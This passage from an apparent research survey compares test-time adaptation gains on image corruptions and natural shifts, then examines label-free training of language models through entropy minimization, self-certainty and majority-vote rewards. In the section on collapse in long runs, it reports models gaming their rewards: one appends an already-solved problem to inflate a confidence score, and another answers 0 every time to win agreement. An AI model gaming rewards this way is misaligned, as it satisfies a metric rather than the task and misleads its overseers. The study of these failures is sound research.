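The best combination of learning rate and number of steps reached 73.7% accuracy, and the worst, four steps at a rate of 0.05, reached 14.5%, a difference of 59.2 points. For SHOT the difference was 64.4 points. Accuracy can also drop sharply between nearby settings. At a learning rate of 0.005, one step gives almost the best result in the table, but five steps cut that accuracy by more than half.

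Zhao and colleagues found that using test labels to choose when to stop adapting can reduce accuracy on later images. For each batch, they ran SHOT for up to 50 steps, used the true labels to pick the step at which the model did best on that batch, and passed that version of the model on to the next batch. Accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly, because the selected model had adapted too closely to the current batch and was a poor starting point for later ones.

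The benchmark therefore either resets the model after each batch, so that a choice made for one batch cannot harm the next, or uses the labels to choose one learning rate and number of steps for the whole stream. It does this for both corruptions and natural shifts.

### Do settings chosen on corruptions suit natural shifts?

A method tuned on corruptions might gain less on drawings only because its settings do not suit them. But the settings that Rusak and colleagues tuned on ImageNet-C's extra corruptions also worked well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

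Cygert and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing the transferred settings with the best ones available. They tried 8 combinations of learning rate and momentum (how much each update carries over from earlier ones), plus 8 more for EATA and SAR, which have extra settings. The settings that did best on ImageNet-C were also the best on ImageNet-R for five of the six methods that needed tuning, and came within 0.04 points of the best for the sixth, MEMO.

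The table shows their gains in percentage points under four ways of choosing settings. "Other corruptions" means the settings that did best on ImageNet-C, or on CIFAR-100-C when ImageNet-C was the test set. "100 labels" means the settings that did best on 100 randomly chosen labeled test images. The median is a typical setting, and oracle selection uses all the test labels.

| Method | Test set | Other corruptions | 100 labels | Median | Oracle |
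|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | ImageNet-C | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Tent | ImageNet-R | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Tent | DomainNet | −2.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| EATA | ImageNet-C | −3.4 | 14.3 | 0.8 | 18.0 |
| EATA | ImageNet-R | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| EATA | DomainNet | −1.3 | −1.4 | −2.8 | −0.3 |

Tent gains at least four times as much on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-R however its settings are chosen, and it loses accuracy on DomainNet even when the test labels are used to choose them. Tuning therefore does not explain Tent's gap. EATA's gap does depend on tuning. With the median setting, EATA gains more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C, and it gains much more on corruptions only when labels are used to choose the setting.

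The transfer from CIFAR-100-C to ImageNet-C failed for EATA, leaving it below the unadapted model, although both test sets contain the same corruptions. One likely reason is that some settings depend on the number of classes. To find repetitive images, EATA compares each image's predicted probabilities with the running average of earlier ones, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If the average is spread evenly over *K* classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of

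$$\frac{1/K}{\sqrt{K\cdot(1/K)^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

which is about 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.32 for 10. Less confident predictions have higher similarities. A threshold of 0.05 thus lets confident images through on ImageNet but would reject nearly every image on CIFAR-10.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) set EATA's threshold for repetitive images to 0.05 on CIFAR-10-C. EATA then differed from plain BN adaptation by only 0.09 points on average. The paper attributes this to EATA's filtering for reliable images, but the threshold for repetitive images is the likelier cause, so the result probably reflects that setting rather than EATA itself.

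Cygert and colleagues also report an apparent exception on ImageNet-V2, where MEMO gained 4.5 points. But their ResNet-50 was only 58.7% accurate before adaptation, compared with the 63.2% that Burns and Steinhardt measured. MEMO raised the accuracy to 63.2%, so the gain may only make up for a difference in how the two groups prepared the images.

### Choosing settings without labels

A hospital or a car maker has no test labels to tune with, so a realistic comparison must choose settings another way. Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy is the worst option, because it selects runs that have collapsed. When Cygert and colleagues tuned Tent this way, it reached 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model.

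They also tested how consistent predictions stay when an image changes slightly, and how densely images with similar predictions cluster. No signal worked for every method. A signal usually did badly when the method was already optimizing it, so consistency suited the entropy methods and clustering suited the methods trained for consistency. The choice of signal also changed the ranking of methods. With oracle selection, EATA came second and Tent sixth, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five label-free strategies.

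Another approach is to compare the adapted models' accuracy on labeled data like the training set. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this to work. It compares many models' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with their accuracy under Gaussian noise. The R² between the two, where 1 is a perfect straight line, was 0.18 before adaptation and 0.99 after BN adaptation. The adapted model that does best on ordinary images should therefore also do best on the noisy ones.

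Their explanation is that BN adaptation leaves mostly a change of scale in the features that enter the last layer, and for Gaussian data such a change gives an exact straight line. Before adaptation, the average features of a class pointed in different directions for clean and noisy images, with a cosine similarity of 0.69. Adaptation raised the similarity to 0.99.

The next table shows how many percentage points Tent's accuracy fell below the best available when Kim and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on ordinary images or by lowest entropy. The figures are averages over several kinds of setting.

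| Test set | Chosen by accuracy on ordinary images | Chosen by lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.6 | 32.3 |

The largest miss was 9.7 points, for the learning rate on ImageNet-C, because models adapted with very small learning rates did not fall on the line. The approach also needs labeled data from the original distribution, which strict test-time adaptation does not allow.

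Cygert and colleagues had less success with the same signal. EATA scored 7.1 points lower on ImageNet-C and 5.9 points lower on ImageNet-R than it did with oracle selection, and the ImageNet-R loss was most of its gain from adaptation. Realistic tuning therefore shrinks the reported gains on both kinds of shift, and it can shrink those on natural shifts proportionally more.

Choosing settings with 100 labeled test images worked better than most label-free signals and usually came within one point of oracle selection. But settings that work well on one stream can still fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with the settings from ImageNet-C and 60.4% with the best settings.

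### Limits on computing time

In the usual test, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished with the current one. Alfarra and colleagues instead deliver batches as fast as the unadapted network can classify them. While a method is still processing one batch, the most recently adapted version of the network classifies any others that arrive, and the method does not adapt to them. Tent takes about three times as long as the unadapted network, so it adapts to one batch in three. MEMO adapts to one in 54, and DDA, which cleans each image with a diffusion model, to one in 810.

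The table shows a ResNet-50's gains in top-1 error, in percentage points, with and without the time limit. ImageNet-3DCC is a later corruption benchmark whose filters use the estimated distance to each part of the scene.

| Method | ImageNet-C, no limit | ImageNet-C, limit | ImageNet-R, no limit | ImageNet-R, limit | ImageNet-3DCC, no limit | ImageNet-3DCC, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
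| SHOT | 22.1 | 22.9 | −6.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Tent | 24.7 | 20.4 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| CoTTA | 20.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −1.7 |
| EATA | 30.0 | 26.4 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| SAR | 25.8 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 2.5 |

Without the limit, SAR (2023) had a lower error on ImageNet-C than SHOT (2020), at 56.2% against 59.9%. With the limit, SHOT had the lower error, at 59.1% against 63.4%. SHOT does better on all three test sets when it adapts to fewer batches, which suggests that its recommended settings make it adapt too much. EATA had a lower error than both methods with and without the limit because it decides which images to skip without computing gradients.

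Benchmarks that allow ample computing time make slow methods look better, but they do not favor corruptions over natural shifts. Under a time limit, Tent lost about 17% of its gain on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and SAR, CoTTA and EATA each lost a larger share on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C.

The main protocol of Alfarra and colleagues also helps adaptation methods by having a second copy of the network classify the batches they miss. *Tempora* (2026) assumes a single network, measures time in milliseconds, and in its strictest test counts every missed batch as wrong. When batches arrived as fast as the unadapted ResNet-50 could process them, Tent served only 41% of them. It correctly classified 40.3% of the images it served, or 16.6% of all images. The unadapted network scored 18.2%, and BN adaptation, which needs almost no extra time, scored 30.8%.

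*Tempora* made 240 comparisons on ImageNet-C, one for each pairing of 15 corruptions with 16 time constraints. CMF, a 2024 method, was the most accurate on ten of the corruptions when time was unlimited, but it won only 29 of the 240 timed comparisons and did worse than the unadapted network in 79. In one kind of test, methods had to stop adapting after one second. Most gradient-based methods then fell to 0.1% accuracy because their running estimates of the means and variances came from too few batches. A version of SHOT that keeps the stored statistics stayed at 32.2%.

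### What an average over corruptions hides

An average gain on a corruption benchmark combines very different results for different types of corruption. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested a wide residual network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent gained 13.3 points on average, but 28.0 on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital effects and 5.1 on weather. The three noise corruptions account for 42% of the total gain although they make up only a fifth of the benchmark. Without them, the average would be 9.6 points.

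Tent reduced accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and BN adaptation did so in 7. All were mild changes in appearance, such as the three lowest severities of brightness, on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The largest loss was 1.1 points. Adaptation causes a similarly small loss of accuracy on the photographs in ImageNet-V2.

The study also concludes that the ranking of the three methods is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals of their gains overlap. This is weak evidence, because most of the intervals' width comes from differences between corruptions, which affect all three methods alike. Testing the differences between methods on each condition would be more informative.

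Gains also vary widely across the corruptions in ImageNet-C. At severity 5, Alfarra and colleagues found that BN adaptation reduced error by 28.3 points on pixelation and 6.3 on brightness but raised it by 2.9 on defocus blur. It reduced error by 3.2 points on ImageNet-R, so a benchmark with only defocus blur would have made adaptation look worse on synthetic corruptions than on natural shifts.

### How much of the gap the protocol could explain

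Test conditions shared by corruptions and natural shifts, such as batch size and time limits, explain little of the gap. With the same ResNet-50, Tent gains between four and five times as much on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-R, with large or small batches and with or without a time limit.

The choice of corruptions explains more of the gap. ImageNet-3DCC is as synthetic as ImageNet-C, but BN adaptation gains only 1.8 points on it, less than on ImageNet-R. One possible reason is that its corruptions can affect near and far parts of a scene differently, which BN adaptation handles badly. Alfarra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

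ImageNet-3DCC is also about as hard as ImageNet-Sketch for a ResNet-50, which has an error of 73.9% on the former and, in the experiments of Marsden and colleagues, 75.9% on the latter. BN adaptation reduces error by 1.8 points on the corruptions and 2.3 on the sketches, Tent by 9.4 and 6.4, and EATA by 13.0 and 11.4. The two groups ran the methods separately, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, most of the gap between corruptions and sketches disappears when ImageNet-3DCC replaces ImageNet-C.

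Making natural tests more like corruption tests has a smaller effect. When Rusak and colleagues adapted to each style of ImageNet-D separately, BN adaptation still gained far less than it did on ImageNet-C.

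## Training language models on their own confidence or majority answer

Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling have spread from image classifiers to language models. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to reason better without an answer key by rewarding them for confidence or for agreeing with their own most common answer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Tent as a forerunner. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces confidence rewards to test-time adaptation of image classifiers. The models in these experiments store no batch statistics, so BN adaptation has no counterpart, and the comparison with images concerns only learning from the model's own predictions.

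### The two reward rules

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model writes several answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Ordinarily the rule compares each answer with a known correct one. GRPO, a common algorithm, then scores each answer relative to its group:

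$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so.

The majority-vote reward replaces the known answer with the most frequent answer in the group. An answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 if not. This is pseudo-labeling, and it requires a final answer that a program can extract and compare, such as a number.

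Confidence rewards have no such requirement. Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropy of the model's probabilities at every token and use the negative of that sum as the reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *p*<sub>t</sub> the model's probabilities at step *t*, and *U* a distribution that gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the reward grows as the model rules out more tokens.

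### A vote over sixteen answers

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and the correct answer is 12. The table shows three possible outcomes. Its last column counts the answers that get the same reward they would get if graded with an answer key.

| Model | Answers | Majority | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 12 ten times, 15 three times, 20 three times | 12 | 16 of 16 |
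| Usually wrong, with one common mistake | 12 four times, 15 nine times, 20 three times | 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Usually wrong, with scattered mistakes | 12 twice, 15 three times, eleven other answers once each | 15 | 11 of 16 |

In the first case the mean reward is 10/16, or 0.625. Before the division by *s*, each answer of 12 scores +0.375 and every other answer scores −0.625, the same as with an answer key. In the second case each answer of 15 scores +0.44 and each correct answer scores −0.56, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

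The third case resembles a result in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On a hard mathematics test, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer even when that was wrong too, and so rightly earned 0. *TTRL* gives this as a reason why its method works, but the 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the third case, 11 of 16 rewards are correct, yet training makes only the three wrong 15s more probable.

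Voting also magnifies the model's initial advantage or disadvantage. With two possible answers and ties broken at random, the majority of 16 attempts is right about 79% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, and about 21% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) therefore predicts that training on the majority answer will help as long as the vote is more accurate than single answers.

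He and colleagues calculate where one round of voting leads. If the majority answer has probability *p* and its reward stays fixed, training moves that probability toward

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the starting model. With β = 1, the wrong answer 15 in the second case rises from 0.56 to 0.78, and a second round takes it to 0.90. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the most probable answer to a question approaches a probability of 1 whether or not it is correct.

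### The gains reported in 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's unlabeled questions and tested it on the same questions, as in offline adaptation. The model wrote 64 answers to each question for the vote, and training used 32 of them. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are American high-school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and the Llama models from Meta.

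| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as when it trained on the same test questions with the correct answers.

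Agarwal and colleagues kept training and test questions separate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems without answers, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 24.9% to 42.9%. GRPO with the correct answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, reached 43.9%. A second model, trained on 25,000 programming problems, rose from 22.3% to 27.0% on two coding tests, compared with 25.4% for GRPO. They used a validation set to stop every reinforcement-learning run early, which would hide any later decline.

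Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 67.3% to 79.2%. It reached 82.0% when the reward was based on majority voting instead, and 82.6% when it was based on correct answers.

### Wrong answers that cancel and wrong answers that add up

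An image classifier can gain from images it misclassifies if its errors are not concentrated in a few classes. Experiments on language models support this condition and contradict a stricter one, that the training signal must be right more often than wrong in every group of similar inputs.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 32 problems, chosen because the model's majority answer to them was almost always wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. This closely resembles Press and colleagues' finding that Tent keeps most of its gain without the images the model classifies correctly.

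Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why this can happen. One update combines the gradients of many problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether the errors they cause point in the same direction. The sum of 100 equal-sized errors is 100 times as long as one error if they all point the same way, but only about ten times as long if their directions are unrelated. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so their sum grows faster than the sum of unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

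Updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers on all five models tested, within the margin of error and after correction for sampling noise. In a control experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same fraction by a shared rule, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers, destroyed that direction.

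The same distinction separates a ResNet-50's scattered errors on Gaussian noise from its many "geyser" predictions on fog. This link is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues measured only language models. They also measured whole batches, not groups of similar questions, so the stricter condition remains untested in its exact form.

Wrong votes can still do harm over a whole run. Training with correct answers ended ahead of majority voting in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), majority-vote training improved a model and then rapidly made it worse. The votes had become steadily less accurate before the decline, and masking the wrong ones stabilized the training. The two papers are compatible if errors that cancel within one update slowly become more alike over many updates.

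### Gains from repairing how a model answers

Part of the gain on corrupted images comes from correcting a weakness specific to networks with batch normalization. Similarly, part of a language model's gain from training on its own confidence can come from correcting a fault in how it responds to prompts. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training with Intuitor, which rewards the model for confidence in its own answers, raised this to 71.1%. Most of the ability must have been present already, because a reward for confidence contains no information about arithmetic.

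*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards based on a model's own confidence and attributed the early gains mainly to better instruction-following. Reasoning improved only a little and then got worse. Instruction-tuned models, which have already learned to follow prompts, gained little or lost accuracy. Similarly, ResNets trained on distorted images gain less from adaptation on ImageNet-C.

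Zuo and colleagues' results contain another hint of a superficial fault. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 25.9% to 71.2% and shortened its average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so before this training the model probably ran on until many of its answers were cut off.

Changing only the prompt can raise a model's score as much as training does. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, a 2025 paper, reports that its method, which rewards answers with similar meanings, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured 49.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same test before any such training, using the benchmark's original prompt format. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests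 that a different prompt would have produced much of the 18-point gain without the training.

Two further results are hard to explain if training helps only when the reward identifies correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains from lowering entropy on one unlabeled example for about ten updates. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which raising entropy improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by about 25%. If raising and lowering entropy both help, at least some of the gain must come from something other than confidence in the right answers.

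Superficial faults do not explain all of the gains. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, yet training on its own majority answers raised its AIME 2024 score from 51.7% to 69.2%. He et al. also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% after such training, whereas a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model was right on only 50.8% of problems. (They name the test as AIME 2024, but Zuo et al. give 68.1% for AMC.) Training therefore does more than make the model settle on its initial majority answers. The additional gain could come from better reasoning or from the repair of a fault that affected many problems at once.

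The language-model evidence supports the idea that some of the gain is repair, and Zhang and colleagues say this about their own models, but the analogy with batch normalization is an inference.

### Beyond mathematics

Gains on mathematics are a poor guide to gains on other subjects, just as gains on CIFAR-10-C are a poor guide to gains on Office-Home. Zuo and colleagues' method raised three of the four models in the table by at least 15 points on MATH-500, but changed GPQA accuracy by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, even though they trained on the GPQA questions themselves. The answer format may contribute to the difference, because GPQA questions have four options and wrong answers therefore coincide more often than they do on questions with numerical answers.

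Agarwal and colleagues found no useful gain on a test of predicting an individual's values from statements about that person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after, which they attribute to confidence that reflects biases from pretraining. When they minimized entropy directly, without reinforcement learning, accuracy on LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) fell from 18.4% to 17.2%. They attribute the drop to entropy minimization helping only on data close enough to what the model saw in pretraining. They draw the comparison with image models themselves, citing Tent in support.

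Other results show that gains do not always stay within one subject. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor only on mathematics raised its accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training it with the correct mathematical answers lowered its accuracy to 8.5%. The Intuitor-trained model gained only 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. If training partly teaches a model to produce well-formed answers, it should help most on tests where the model's answers were badly formed before training, whatever the subject.

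### Collapse in long runs

Tent first improves a network and then degrades it, and the same pattern appears in language models. Zhang et al. found that accuracy generally peaked within about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below the starting level, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards. Rewarding the majority answer at first matched or beat rewarding the correct answer, but accuracy later fell while the majority reward kept rising. The most stable settings delayed this collapse until about step 1,000.

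How the model collapses depends on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favors short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability, and the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average entropy favors repetition. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested an entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Self-certainty was more stable in their runs, but only when they computed it with the model being trained. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the answers, the trained model began, around step 100, to raise its score by appending an unrelated problem that it had already solved.

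Majority voting also has a trivial solution, in which the model gives the same answer on every attempt, whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions, one about a sugar solution and the other about a spinning wheel. Both times, the model worked out the correct result but gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

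The number of training problems affects whether training is stable, an effect with no clear counterpart in the image experiments. He and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 600 and found that training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Zuo and colleagues' gains on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, therefore do not show that the method would work on a large collection.

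Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation that resembles the shared bias through which entropy minimization can give a whole batch of images the same class. In his model, every problem has two possible answers, and the logit of problem *i* is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where *u*<sub>i</sub> belongs to that problem alone and *v* is shared by all of them. For example, *v* could be a general preference for answering 0. Majority voting makes each problem more certain of its current answer, but with *N* problems each gets only 1/*N* of the training. The shared part collects a contribution from every problem, so its growth does not slow as *N* increases. While the problems are still undecided, any small common push grows, and with enough problems it grows large enough to flip the minority before they have settled.

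In simulations, the threshold was roughly inversely proportional to the square of λ. For a model that starts out 62% sure of each answer, Ding's formulas put the threshold at about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows λ for a real language model. When Ding trained a small transformer without labels, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

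The theory predicts that less confident models collapse sooner, and He and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction training, collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Its stability casts doubt on He and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable. In Ding's simplified model, sufficiently confident models never collapse. That may be why Tent did not degrade in very long runs on CIFAR-10, but this is an inference, since Ding did not test image classifiers.

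Several papers try to prevent collapse by using the model's signals more selectively. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when the vote meets a strict standard of agreement, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons among a model's answers. Ding tested a bonus for spreading answers evenly, much like the one in SHOT. The bonus stopped the small transformer from giving the same answer every time, but the model then collapsed in another shared direction and still lost accuracy.
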